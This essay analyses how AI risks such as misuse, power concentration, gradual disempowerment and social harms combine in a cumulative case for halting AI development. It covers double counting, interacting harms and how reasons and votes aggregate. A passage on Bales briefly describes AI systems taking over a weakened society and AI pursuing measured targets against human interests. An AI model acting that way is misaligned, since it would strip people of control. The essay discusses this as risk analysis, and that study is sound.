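Someone who adds up expected harms needs a different correction, which depends on why two entries coincide. If a pandemic and a dictatorship happen in the same decade, people suffer both, so the sum should include both. But a single dictatorship listed under two names should be counted only once. Removing the 3-point duplicate from the example lowers the expected number of catastrophes from 0.20 to 0.17, and the halt then saves 8.5 points instead of 10.

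### If one risk were solved, how much of the other would remain?

A practical way to estimate how much two risks overlap is to imagine that one has been solved and ask how much of the other would remain. Suppose that strict laws, independent courts and dispersed ownership made it impossible for any small group to gain unchecked power through AI. If the risk of disempowerment would stay at 5%, the two risks don't overlap and there is nothing to subtract. If it would fall to 2%, the other 3 points were already counted under power concentration. If it would fall to zero, the list counts one risk under two names.

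To check whether two risks overlap, we can suppose each one solved in turn and ask what harm the other would still cause. Criminals would still attack hospitals if coups were impossible, and some plotters would presumably find another way to seize power if cyberattacks were impossible, so cyberattacks and coups each deserve an entry. The case for listing racing between developers separately is weaker. If misuse, power concentration, disempowerment and social harms were all solved, it is hard to say what harm racing would still cause, apart from the takeover that the cumulative case sets aside.

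A critic used much the same test in a LessWrong discussion with a writer who had published a disjunctive argument that AI is dangerous for many reasons. The critic asked how hard the writer had tried to imagine each reason with the others assumed false. Would it still be compelling if AI did not rapidly improve its own intelligence and did not seek influence for itself? The writer replied that they had written many of the arguments for that situation, in which developers have succeeded in building AI that tries to do what its users want. The critic accepted this answer and withdrew the question.

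But the critic was not persuaded that the dangers were large. They thought that anyone who proposes a way for the world to end has to support it thoroughly. The response to COVID-19 had also made them slightly more optimistic about how societies cope, though the other participant thought it showed how badly they do. So a list can pass the test and still consist of distinct risks that are all very small.

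A weakness of the test is that its result depends on how we imagine the solution. Dispersed ownership might prevent a dictatorship while making companies compete harder and hand over decisions to AI sooner. Solving power concentration this way would then increase disempowerment. That conflict between remedies would tell us little about whether the original list had counted anything twice.

### Why shares of blame can exceed 100%

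Two causes can each be correctly held responsible for most of the same harm. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain this with a model of disease. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. For example, a light goes on only if the switch is on, the wiring is sound, the bulb works and there is power. Removing any one of these leaves the room dark, so it would be pointless to assign each a percentage of the light.

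Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people per year. The rate is 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking is responsible for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol is responsible for 8 of the 12, or 67%.

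These shares add up to 142%. The simplest explanation is that 1 of the 12 cases would have happened anyway, 3 needed only smoking, 2 needed only alcohol and 6 needed both. Each of those 6 counts in full toward both shares, since removing either habit would have prevented it. Adding the shares would therefore overstate the benefit of ending both habits. The sum is 17 cases (9 + 8), but a campaign that ended both would prevent 11 of the 12.

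People have also made the opposite mistake. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that up to 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Some critics replied that after subtracting the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, far less than 40% was left for work. Rothman and Greenland call this argument fallacious because it assumes that each case has a single cause. They conclude that the sum of such shares "has no upper limit".

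The same is true of AI. Suppose a particular coup would need a disloyal general, AI-controlled weapons that obey him, and AI surveillance to find his opponents. Because the coup needs all three, each is fully responsible for it, and their shares add up to 300%. If the risk of this coup is 2%, controlling the weapons would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, and so would banning the surveillance. Doing both would still lower it by only 2 points. An advocate of a halt who claimed it would lower the risk by 4 points, because it would delay both technologies, would be double-counting.

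Adding up separately estimated benefits can also understate the total. In the original example, where any one catastrophe is enough for disaster, eliminating one of the four risks saves 4.3 points. Four times 4.3 is about 17, but eliminating all four risks would save 18.5, because in some futures two catastrophes would have struck and preventing only one would not avert disaster. So it is safer to estimate the total risk with and without the halt and take the difference than to add up a separate benefit for each risk.

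### Ord's total risk

Ord makes this kind of comparison in *The Precipice*. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes him as measuring an existential risk's importance by how much it contributes to total risk. The critique finds his mathematics of how risks combine very solid and says it brings out some counterintuitive results.

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks of catastrophe, one of 50% and one of 10%. Multiplying the chances of surviving each gives a 45% chance of surviving both, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 55%. Eliminating the larger risk would lower that chance by 45 percentage points and eliminating the smaller would lower it by 5, so the larger risk is nine times as important although it is only five times as likely. Eliminating the smaller risk helps only if humanity survives the larger one. This effect is slight in the running example, where the four risks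 are equal and small.

The measure matters for how people spend money. According to the critique, Ord holds that if nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, the world should ideally spend on each in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. The critique objects that he doesn't justify this rule, and that its apparent source states it only as a conjecture. Anyone who follows the rule needs a list without duplicates, because a danger listed under two names would be funded twice.

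Ord's approach also assumes that the catastrophes are about equally bad, as the running example does. According to *Total existential risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, this assumption lets people compare the risks by probability alone and is typically warranted for existential catastrophes. The assumption is much less plausible for social harms such as job losses or loss of privacy.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his probabilities are meant to show only "the right order of magnitude". Estimates this rough can't settle whether 3 or 4 of disempowerment's 5 points overlap with power concentration, but they might be good enough to tell whether a list contains four dangers or one.

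### Counting the costs twice

*Total existential risk* notes that judging AI by total risk alone makes it look worse than it is, since AI could also bring humanity closer to achieving its potential. In the running example, the 6 points counted against a halt include the loss of such benefits. Opponents of a halt can count the same harm twice when they estimate that figure.

The 6 points already cover slower growth, and therefore most of the tax revenue that governments would lose because of it. If an opponent of a halt added 2 more points for that revenue, the cost would rise to 8, and the 7.8 points left after removing the overlap would no longer justify a halt. Delayed medical discoveries can also be counted twice, if an estimate of slower growth already includes the value of the treatments that patients would have bought.

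Some double counting involves both the benefits and the drawbacks of a halt. An agency with the power to enforce a halt might abuse it, and an analyst can include that danger either as an increase in the risk of power concentration or as a drawback of the halt. If she does both, the halt will look worse than it is. An advocate makes the halt look better than it is if he counts jobs saved from automation as a benefit and also subtracts them from its economic cost.

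## Do the harms make one another worse?

Two harms make each other worse if they do more total damage together than they would separately. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's computers one year, and an epidemic fills its beds the next. The staff cope with the cyberattack by working on paper and with the epidemic by cancelling routine operations. If both happen in the same week, the staff can't find patients' records and don't have enough beds, and people die whom they would have saved in either emergency alone. The running example leaves out this extra harm because it treats two catastrophes as at most twice as bad as one.

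### What two disasters cost together

A separate invented example with only two risks shows how much this can matter. Each disaster has a 5% chance of happening. Either one alone would cause 100 units of harm, and both together would cause 1,000. If the risks are independent, exactly one disaster happens in 9.5% of futures and both happen in 0.25%. The expected harm is 9.5% × 100 + 0.25% × 1,000, or 12 units.

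Now suppose both disasters happen together in 2% of futures, while each still has a 5% chance overall. Each then happens alone in 3% of futures, so the chance of at least one disaster falls from 9.75% to 8%. But the expected loss rises to 26 (6% × 100 + 2% × 1,000). Correlation therefore weakens a disjunctive argument, which relies on the chance of at least one disaster, but it can strengthen the argument that the harms make one another worse.

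Whether it does so depends on how bad the two disasters are together:

| Chance of both | Chance of any disaster | Expected loss if both cost 100 | Expected loss if both cost 200 | Expected loss if both cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25% (independent) | 9.75% | 9.75 | 10 | 12 |
| 2% | 8% | 8 | 10 | 26 |
| 5% (always together) | 5% | 5 | 10 | 50 |

If the two disasters together do 100 units of harm, the second adds nothing, as with extinction. If together they do 200, the harms add up and correlation doesn't change the expected loss. The expected loss is p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + k × P(both), where k is the harm of the two disasters together minus the sum of their separate harms. Here k is 800, so the expected loss is 10 + 800 × P(both). This applies only if the two disasters are distinct, rather than one disaster listed under two names.

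Disasters can coincide because they have a common cause. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a paper on how to define systemic risk, warns of failures across critical infrastructure that relies on a single AI model. A hospital and a bank that both use the model might fail on the same day without either failure causing the other. One disaster can also cause another, for example if thieves steal a powerful model and sell it to terrorists.

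In the example, preventing the first disaster leaves the chance of the second at 5% if the two only share a cause, but lowers it to about 3.2% if the first sometimes triggers the second. In both cases, preventing one disaster removes at least four-fifths of the expected loss of 26. So interaction between the harms doesn't automatically favour a halt, because it also makes a measure against a single risk more valuable.

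### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The "decisive" hypothesis is that a superintelligent system causes it abruptly. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient until an event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

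Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to trace a disturbance through four stages. The stages are easiest to see in an electrical grid. One power station fails, and its load moves to neighbouring lines. Those lines overload and fail too, which puts more strain on the rest. Eventually the grid passes a threshold and blacks out. In a network of AI systems, the first failure might be an error in one system's output, which grows as other systems build on it.

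She applies this to the economy, politics and the military, which she treats as connected systems. Disturbances can also reinforce themselves. For example, a government that increases AI surveillance may provoke resistance, respond with more surveillance, and so weaken its democratic institutions.

Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack infrastructure.

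Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI manipulation had already destabilized, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI failures spread to hospitals and communication networks. Regional conflicts grow into wars while governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response.

The story shows how the harms could interact, but its trigger is much larger than the hypothesis requires. Kasirzadeh writes that even a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society. A simultaneous attack on power grids on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To find out how much the earlier harms contributed, we would have to consider how well a society without them would recover from the same attack.

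Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread, but it does little to show that recovery would be impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence. They note that populations are dispersed and may adapt even after severe disruption.

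A cumulative case for a halt can survive this criticism, because a collapse that took fifty years to repair would still be terrible. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the harms build up to a catastrophe that isn't existential. Anyone who relies on that version has to give the collapse less weight than an existential catastrophe.

### Bales's polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact. Bales examines whether AI could cause one, assuming that AI becomes much more capable and more widely used. He also assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world in the coming decades, that change stays slow enough for humans to keep up with it, and that nobody builds AI agents with insatiable goals. These assumptions are close to the outlook of someone who makes a cumulative case, since they describe a world without a sudden takeover.

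His model consists of three claims. The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause several kinds of harm that are natural and useful to consider separately. He discusses seven: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages and unemployment, and concentrated wealth and power. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms together will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that this damage will be great enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

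Some interactions involve a particular pair of harms. Cyberattacks could make it harder to keep weapons designs secret, for instance, and people who feel alienated by inequality might believe disinformation more readily. But Bales puts more weight on a general mechanism, in which some harms weaken society's capacity to deal with the others. He describes four ways this could happen:

- **Conflict over inequality.** As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow it, with support from a resentful public, and the unrest weakens the state.
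- **Exhaustion.** Responding to one harm uses money, staff and attention that another harm also requires. In Britain, COVID-19 left the health system with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- **Insulated elites.** People who can afford private hospitals and gated communities may notice AI's harms less and have less reason to use their power to fix them.
- **Confusion.** If people hold false beliefs and distrust good sources, they may be unable to agree on what the problem is.

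Bales draws on research into inequality, disasters and past social collapses. This research supports the individual mechanisms, but most of it concerns causes other than AI, and we can't tell from it how strong AI's effects would be. A weakened government could make every harm on the list worse, so Bales doesn't need a separate explanation for each pair of harms. But this also makes the argument fragile, because most of these interactions would be weak if governments proved robust.

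He then describes three pathways to catastrophe. The first is extreme concentration of power, which surveillance and autonomous armies could make very long-lasting. The second is systemic loss of control, where AI systems make the main decisions. They might pursue easily measured targets at the expense of what people care about, for example by raising economic output through heavy pollution. Competition and the loss of human skills would then make it hard for anyone to take back control.

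The third pathway is an AI takeover. A society in crisis might already have handed AI systems a great deal of power, so they would need less ability to seize the rest, and a weakened society would be less able to stop them. A cumulative case that excludes takeover can't count this pathway without bringing that risk back in. But if Bales is right, separating takeover from the other harms is partly artificial, because those harms make it more likely. Someone who thought a takeover improbable in today's society might have to raise their estimate for a society in polycrisis.

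Bales claims that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is more likely than not. He compares his work to NASA studying how a space mission could fail, which doesn't require showing that it will. He largely sets aside AI's benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks, and says he has not established that the risk calls for mitigation. A halt would be an especially demanding form of mitigation, so an advocate who cites Bales would still need to supply most of the argument for it.

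CATASTROPHE is also weaker than it may look, because all three of Bales's claims could be true even if one harm would have been catastrophic without the interactions. Bales therefore concentrates on cases where interactions make the catastrophe much worse or more likely, and only these cases help an argument from interaction.

### When one harm prevents another

Harms can also reduce one another. Bales acknowledges in footnotes that dramatic AI accidents might encourage careful regulation, which could limit other harms, and that AI could increase the capacity of governments that use it well. He also notes that a polycrisis might make people warier of a takeover, but doubts that this would leave society better off overall, given how much a polycrisis would weaken it. He sets the first two effects aside because he is studying scenarios that go badly. That is a reasonable way to study failure,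 but an estimate of expected harm has to include the scenarios where interactions help.

How much warnings help depends on when they come. Suppose the disasters in the two-risk example are independent, except that the first always leads governments to prevent the second. The expected loss falls only from 12 to 9.75, because both disasters would rarely have happened anyway. Small accidents before either disaster could help far more. If the disasters were correlated, and such accidents prompted rules that halved both risks and the 2% chance of both disasters, the expected loss would fall from 26 to 13. That is close to the 12 expected from independent disasters without the rules.

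Gradual harm may give people more opportunities to learn such lessons than a sudden takeover would. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs a "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument, one of three common arguments against taking existential risk from AI seriously. Applied to Kasirzadeh's story, it would say that voters, courts and companies have many years before 2040 to change course.

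They are less likely to use those years if they don't notice the harm, and a slow decline in trust may not lead to an inquiry the way a train crash does. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from repeated everyday use of AI can build up without any single event that clearly breaks a safety requirement. These harms may therefore attract less attention than a catastrophe that people can easily imagine. So accidents with dangerous weapons or power grids might prompt regulation while social harms continue to accumulate.

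*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a published reply to Kasirzadeh, argues that scenarios like hers and the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues assume uninterrupted technological progress and oversimplify by ignoring how technology becomes embedded in society. This is a fair challenge to a scenario in which AI keeps spreading while public anger grows. But it doesn't show that society's reactions would make things better, since a frightened government might buy more surveillance. There seems to be no comparable reply to Bales's paper.

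Greater state capacity also has both benefits and dangers. Software that helps a health ministry find unvaccinated children could help an interior ministry find dissidents. Bales suggests that AI could first weaken a state, making a coup easier, and that the new rulers could then use AI to make the state very strong. Greater capacity would then reduce the danger from terrorists but increase the danger from the government.

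### Would a halt stop the build-up?

A halt would leave existing AI systems in use, and much of the harm is supposed to come from everyday use. This is a problem for advocates who argue for a halt on the grounds that harms accumulate. Companies could continue automating jobs with existing models, and propagandists could continue making fake videos. If those activities were already wearing down society's resilience, a halt might only slow the process.

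A halt fits Bales's model better, because he assumes that AI will become much more capable. A halt would prevent that while it lasted, and might give institutions time to recover. Its effect therefore depends on how much of the interaction between harms comes from new capabilities and how much from the spread of existing ones.

Kasirzadeh recommends a monitoring network rather than a halt. Its member bodies would monitor particular sectors and share data about accumulating harm, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine the network with central oversight of advanced AI development. Her hypothesis supports paying attention to how harms interact, but someone could accept it in full and still prefer her network to a halt.

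### What nobody has measured

Existing models mostly deal with one kind of risk at a time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, estimates harm from factors such as the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much it costs. A model like this could estimate the damage cyberattacks would do to hospitals, but it would need more data to estimate how much worse that damage would be during mass unemployment.

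*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) observes that current methods often analyse routes to harm individually, and proposes future work on network models of how risks combine and amplify. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that current methods cannot handle the number of variables and changing interactions involved. The paper also excludes labour displacement and algorithmic bias from its scope, so even solving the problems it discusses might leave out many of the social harms in a cumulative case for a halt.

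Bales's seven harms form 21 pairs. If each harm either happens or doesn't, describing how likely every combination is takes 127 separate probabilities. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which events affect the probability of which others. These need fewer numbers because the modeller leaves out links that seem unimportant. But experts still have to estimate the remaining links, and Jackson and colleagues report that well-calibrated estimates are hard to obtain.

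Society's capacity to respond is just as hard to measure. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts a framework designed for assessing countries so that it covers what AI companies contribute to resilience. It treats resilience as always specific to a particular threat. If that is right, it complicates Bales's general mechanism. An epidemic that exhausts nurses doesn't necessarily weaken a bank's defences against hackers, although the responses to the epidemic and to a cyberattack might both suffer if the same government officials had to manage them.

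Some writers claim more than this evidence supports. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies Kasirzadeh's idea to jobs and claims that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning are likely to set off cascades that lead to catastrophic transitions, which it compares to the industrial revolution. That period brought severe hardship and unrest, but industrial societies survived it, so the comparison is better evidence of disruption than of collapse.

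Kasirzadeh calls for simulations, early warning signs and better ways to calculate how smaller risks combine. She does not try to locate the critical thresholds. When critics object that her model is too complex for prediction, she answers that the complexity is realistic and shows why monitoring is needed. This is a good reason to collect data, but it gives a government no estimate of how close society is to a threshold today.

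To estimate expected loss, we need both the chance that the harms coincide and the extra damage when they do. We can't learn that chance directly by waiting for disasters. In the two-risk example, a rise from 0.25% to 2% in the chance of both disasters more than doubles the expected loss, but at either figure we would most likely see no double disaster. We could learn more from smaller events. Researchers could compare similar cyberattacks on towns with well-staffed and overstretched public services, and see whether the overstretched towns suffered more and took longer to recover. They could also check whether towns that had suffered one AI-related harm became more likely to suffer another, after allowing for causes such as poverty that might explain both.

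## Can unlike harms, and people with unlike reasons, be added together?

In the running example, the four catastrophes are equally bad, and the downsides of a halt are measured in the same unit, percentage points of catastrophe risk. Real harms have no obvious common unit. Because of AI, a town might lose forty lives, two thousand jobs, its newspaper's freedom to criticise the mayor and most of its residents' trust in what they see online. Adding up these losses requires a way to compare them. Counting the people who support a halt raises a similar problem, because a majority might want one without agreeing on any reason for it.

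### A price for every harm

Cost-benefit analysis converts each harm into money, often based on how much people would pay to avoid it. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the analyst uses that figure as the value of preventing a death. She can use wages to value lost work, and surveys to value privacy or trust. She then adds up the harms a halt would prevent and subtracts the benefits it would forgo.

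This method counts every effect, however small. If AI-written spam costs a billion people $20 each, the analyst enters a loss of $20 billion, the same amount she would enter for 2,000 deaths. If a halt would deprive a billion people of software worth $20 to each of them, she enters that loss too. The sum therefore includes social harms from AI, but also the minor conveniences that a halt would take away.

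Critics object that how much people would pay depends on how much they have. A banker may offer more than a cleaner to avoid the same risk, so the method gives his safety more weight unless the analyst corrects for income. Critics also doubt that liberty has a price. Many people wouldn't sell their vote for any sum, and it isn't clear what number to enter for a refusal. Defenders can reply that governments make these trade-offs anyway. A state that spends its last million on a hospital instead of a court has compared health with justice, even if it never put a price on either.

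The analyst doesn't need exact values if a wide range of them supports the same decision. Nair, in *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, notes that giving each reason a single number makes all reasons comparable, and suggests that sets of numbers might avoid this. Suppose the analyst has no idea how bad the social catastrophe in the running example would be, and allows anything from harmless to as bad as each of the other three harms. If the harms simply add up, the halt saves between 7.5 and 10 points. Even the low figure exceeds the 6 points lost by halting, so she can recommend the halt without settling how bad the social catastrophe would be. But if 3 of disempowerment's 5 points duplicate harm already counted under power concentration, the range falls to between 6 and 8.5. If the social catastrophe were harmless, the halt would then only break even.

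### Many small losses against one grave loss

Cost-benefit analysis implies that enough spam could outweigh a death. Many people find this unacceptable, but they still accept adding harms together in some cases. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, describes two common judgements. We ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death. But we ought to save one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm.

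Voorhoeve defends a principle, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", that fits both judgements. Under it, smaller claims can add up against a larger one only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. Philosophers call such views limited aggregation, but they disagree about what makes a claim irrelevant. According to Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Voorhoeve argued in 2014 that a claim to have a finger saved is irrelevant to a claim to have a life saved because nobody may prefer saving their own finger to saving another person's life.

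If this is right, how much each person loses can matter more than how many people lose something. When lives are at stake, spam and slightly worse privacy might not count, even if they affect billions, but decades of unemployment or a wrongful imprisonment might be serious enough to count. An advocate of a halt who accepted limited aggregation would therefore have to sort social harms by severity before adding any of them.

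The same rule applies to the benefits that would be lost in a halt. Cheaper software for everyone could not outweigh the harm to victims of an AI-assisted epidemic. But a patient who dies because a halt delayed a cure has as strong a claim as those victims. An opponent who argues that a halt would slow growth would have to show that slower growth causes grave losses to someone, for example by leaving a poor country unable to pay for vaccinations.

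Limited aggregation restricts adding harms across people, but not necessarily within one life. A woman who loses her job to automation, her savings to a voice-cloning scam and her reputation to a deepfake has one large complaint rather than three small ones. AI's moderate harms therefore make a stronger case for a halt if they fall on the same people than if they are scattered across the population.

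Small risks of grave harm are harder to classify. If a halt delays a cure, perhaps one person in a million will die, and nobody knows who. Each person's complaint is tiny if it is discounted by the probability of death, and might then drop out of the sum. But somebody does die, and judged by that result the complaint could hardly be graver. An advocate who discounts deaths from a delayed cure by their probability has to do the same for deaths from an unlikely cyberattack.

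Hart considers a "fatal dilemma" that Joe Horton raised in 2018 to be the biggest problem for these views. Suppose a lost finger is too minor to weigh against a death but not against a lost hand, and a lost hand is serious enough to weigh against a death. On such a view, we should save one dying person rather than a million fingers. We may also have to save another million fingers rather than a thousand hands. Now suppose we must choose between the two groups we would save and the two we would not. If only claims serious enough to weigh against the gravest one count, the fingers are ignored on both sides. A thousand hands may then outweigh one death, in which case we should save the two groups we rejected when the choices were separate.

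A different rule, which counts a claim if it is relevant to any claim on the other side, avoids this result but has its own problem. One dying person first wins against a million people who would each lose a finger, because a lost finger is not relevant to a death. If we then add someone who would lose a hand to the dying person's side, the finger claims become relevant to the hand claim and may win, so adding a claim to a side can make it lose.

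A cumulative case is a combination of this kind. The same moral rule might give an official opposite answers depending on whether they compare each AI harm with its share of the halt's downsides or compare them all at once. Hart argues that the dilemma is neither real nor fatal, so limited aggregation may still be defensible. Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, finds difficulties both in versions of partial aggregation about which outcomes are worse and in versions about which acts are permissible. The second kind has trouble ranking alternatives, which is awkward for a government choosing among a halt, a shorter halt and no halt.

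### How reasons combine

Even harms with a common unit don't always give reasons that add up. They do in Nair's example of a cinema and a restaurant on the far side of a bridge with a $25 toll. The film is worth $20 to him and the meal $15, so neither alone justifies the toll, but together they do. A cumulative case for a halt has the same structure, with the halt's downsides as the toll.

Nair then supposes that the film and the restaurant's only sitting are at the same time. Each is still a reason to cross, but together they are no stronger than the film alone, because he can't have both. If going to the film only makes dinner harder to get to, Nair suggests weighting the meal by the probability of getting to it. With these prices, crossing is worthwhile only if that probability is more than one in three.

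If the main benefit of a halt is time, the reasons for it can compete for that time. Suppose legislators had time during a two-year halt to work on either rules against AI-enabled coups or support for displaced workers, but not both. The two reasons together would then be worth little more than the better one alone. An advocate who counts every reason in full assumes that governments will use the time well on every problem.

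Reasons can also weaken each other. Prakken's *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* describes a runner for whom heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home. Rain makes the heat more bearable, so together they may be a weaker reason than either alone. For another runner, the combination may even be a reason to go out. Similarly, one critic of AI may fear that convincing fakes will make people believe anything, while another fears they will make people believe nothing. Both would be bad, but people who trust no video are harder to fool with a fake one.

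Prakken concludes that we can't in general calculate the strength of combined reasons from their separate strengths. He adds two rules. The first is that once a combination applies, nobody may argue from one of its parts as if the rest were unknown. For example, a critic who has accepted that distrust limits the power of fakes can't later argue as if fakes had their full power. The second is that flawed reasons must stay out of the combination, so people should test each reason separately before weighing the sound ones together.

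Nair is more optimistic about addition. He proposes keeping it for reasons that aren't derivative, though he admits that it is often unclear which these are. *The Composition of Reasons* (2013) instead treats several reasons as forming one complex reason, and whole reasons as more fundamental than their parts. Someone deciding about a halt could apply this by describing two futures in full, one with the halt and one without, and asking which is better. That avoids errors in adding, but makes it harder for a critic to tell which harm contributes most to the conclusion.

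### Eighty votes for a halt and eighty against every reason

A group's majority judgements can contradict each other even when each person reasons well. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) starts with the example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable only if the contract was valid and he broke it. The first judge thinks the contract was valid but he didn't break it, the second thinks he broke it but it was invalid, and the third accepts both claims. Two of the three judges accept each claim, yet two find him not liable. List and Pettit call this conflict the discursive dilemma.

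The dilemma also arises when any one reason would be enough. Imagine 100 voters in five groups of 20. Everyone agrees that a halt is justified if at least one of four AI risks is serious enough. Each of the first four groups thinks a different risk is serious enough, and the fifth thinks none is.

| Group of 20 voters | Misuse? | Power concentration? | Gradual disempowerment? | Social harms? | Halt? |
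|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Second | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Third | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fourth | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fifth | No | No | No | No | No |
| Total | 20 yes, 80 no | 20 yes, 80 no | 20 yes, 80 no | 20 yes, 80 no | 80 yes, 20 no |

None of these voters makes a cumulative case. Each of the 80 supporters considers one reason sufficient and rejects the other three. A newspaper that reported the result as public concern about all four risks would be wrong about every voter.

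If the electorate votes only on the halt, it adopts one by 80 to 20. If it votes on the four reasons and follows the results, it rejects all four and therefore the halt. List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, give all voters equal weight, settle each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

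Moen, in *Collectivizing Public Reason*, discusses ways to relax these demands. One is to require a very large majority on every question. There are five questions here, the four reasons and the halt itself, so the threshold would have to be above 80%. These voters would fall just short on all five and decide nothing.

The halt's supporters could also vote strategically. If the result depends on the votes about reasons, they could agree to back misuse as a reason, whether or not they believe it. They would need 31 of the 60 supporters who reject that reason to join the 20 who accept it. Moen doesn't regard such votes as necessarily insincere, because people may be choosing the overall result they find most acceptable. But the reasons a coalition publishes would then be poor evidence of what its members believe.

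Whether the 80 votes are good evidence for a halt depends on how people make mistakes. Suppose none of the four risks justifies a halt, but each voter has a one-in-three chance of wrongly thinking that any given one does, independently of the others. About 80% of voters would then accept at least one risk and support a halt, while about two-thirds would correctly reject each risk. The votes on the individual risks would be more reliable than the vote on the halt. But if people are good at noticing danger and bad at saying what it is, the vote on the halt could be right even though no explanation of the danger won a majority.

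### Agreement without shared reasons

Voters often elect a government for unlike reasons, and nobody thinks this makes the result invalid. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a similar practice in courts, where judges agree on a result, and on fairly narrow explanations for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. He considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people who differ deeply to show each other respect. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, suggest that such agreements also play a large part in democratic discussion.

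This supports the 80 voters only in part, because they agree on a result but share no explanation for it, even a narrow one. If they looked for one, they might all accept, for example, that companies are building powerful systems faster than outsiders can check them. A person worried about weapons and a person worried about coups could both agree with that, and an official could use it to decide which projects the halt covers.

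Philosophers disagree about how much more a legitimate decision needs. Moen writes about public reason, the idea that political decisions must be justified to everyone bound by them. The convergence view requires only that people have their own good reasons for the same decision, and that others can understand them as reasons. The consensus view requires reasons that all reasonable people can accept, but Moen notes that even John Rawls, its best-known defender, didn't require people to agree on which reason was decisive. The 80 votes could therefore be legitimate on either view if the four worries are reasonable.

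Moen still thinks groups should look for reasons in common. People who want others to adopt their reasons have to share what they know and listen to objections. A halt's opponents would benefit too. The 20 voters in the fifth group must obey the halt, and at present the majority can offer them only four explanations, each of which most of its own members reject.

### Four different halts

People worried about different risks may also want different things from a halt. The table gives one plausible version of what each group might ask for.

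| Main worry | What to stop | When to start again |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, especially weapons | Training systems with dangerous skills in biology or hacking | When safeguards reliably keep those skills from attackers |
| Power concentration, especially tyranny | Training by companies, governments and armies, including secret projects | When courts and legislatures can check whoever controls the systems |
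| Gradual disempowerment | Training any more capable system, perhaps for decades | When people would keep their influence even if nobody needed their work |
| Social harms, especially lost jobs | Training systems that replace workers, and some uses of existing ones | When displaced workers have secure incomes |

A voter who fears for her job might gain little from a halt that covers only biology and hacking. Voters worried about weapons might see no reason to give up better accounting software. Someone who fears tyranny might oppose any halt that exempts the army, because the army could end up with the most capable systems. If each group accepted only its own version, 80 voters would support "a halt" but only 20 would support each specific proposal. Voting on the conclusion without the reasons would no longer help, because the groups would not share a conclusion.

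Most people would probably compromise to some extent. The supporters could combine their demands in one very broad halt, but that would give up more benefits, and some of them would decide it was no longer worth it. The coalition would still have a majority if it lost 29 of its 80 members, so one whole group could leave, but not two.

The supporters could divide again over when to end the halt. Suppose new safeguards satisfy the voters worried about weapons, and income support then satisfies those worried about jobs. Support falls from 80 voters to 60, then to 40. If the halt ends when it loses its majority, the remaining 40 supporters get nothing they were waiting for. If it continues until all four conditions hold, 60 voters may have to live under a halt they don't want.

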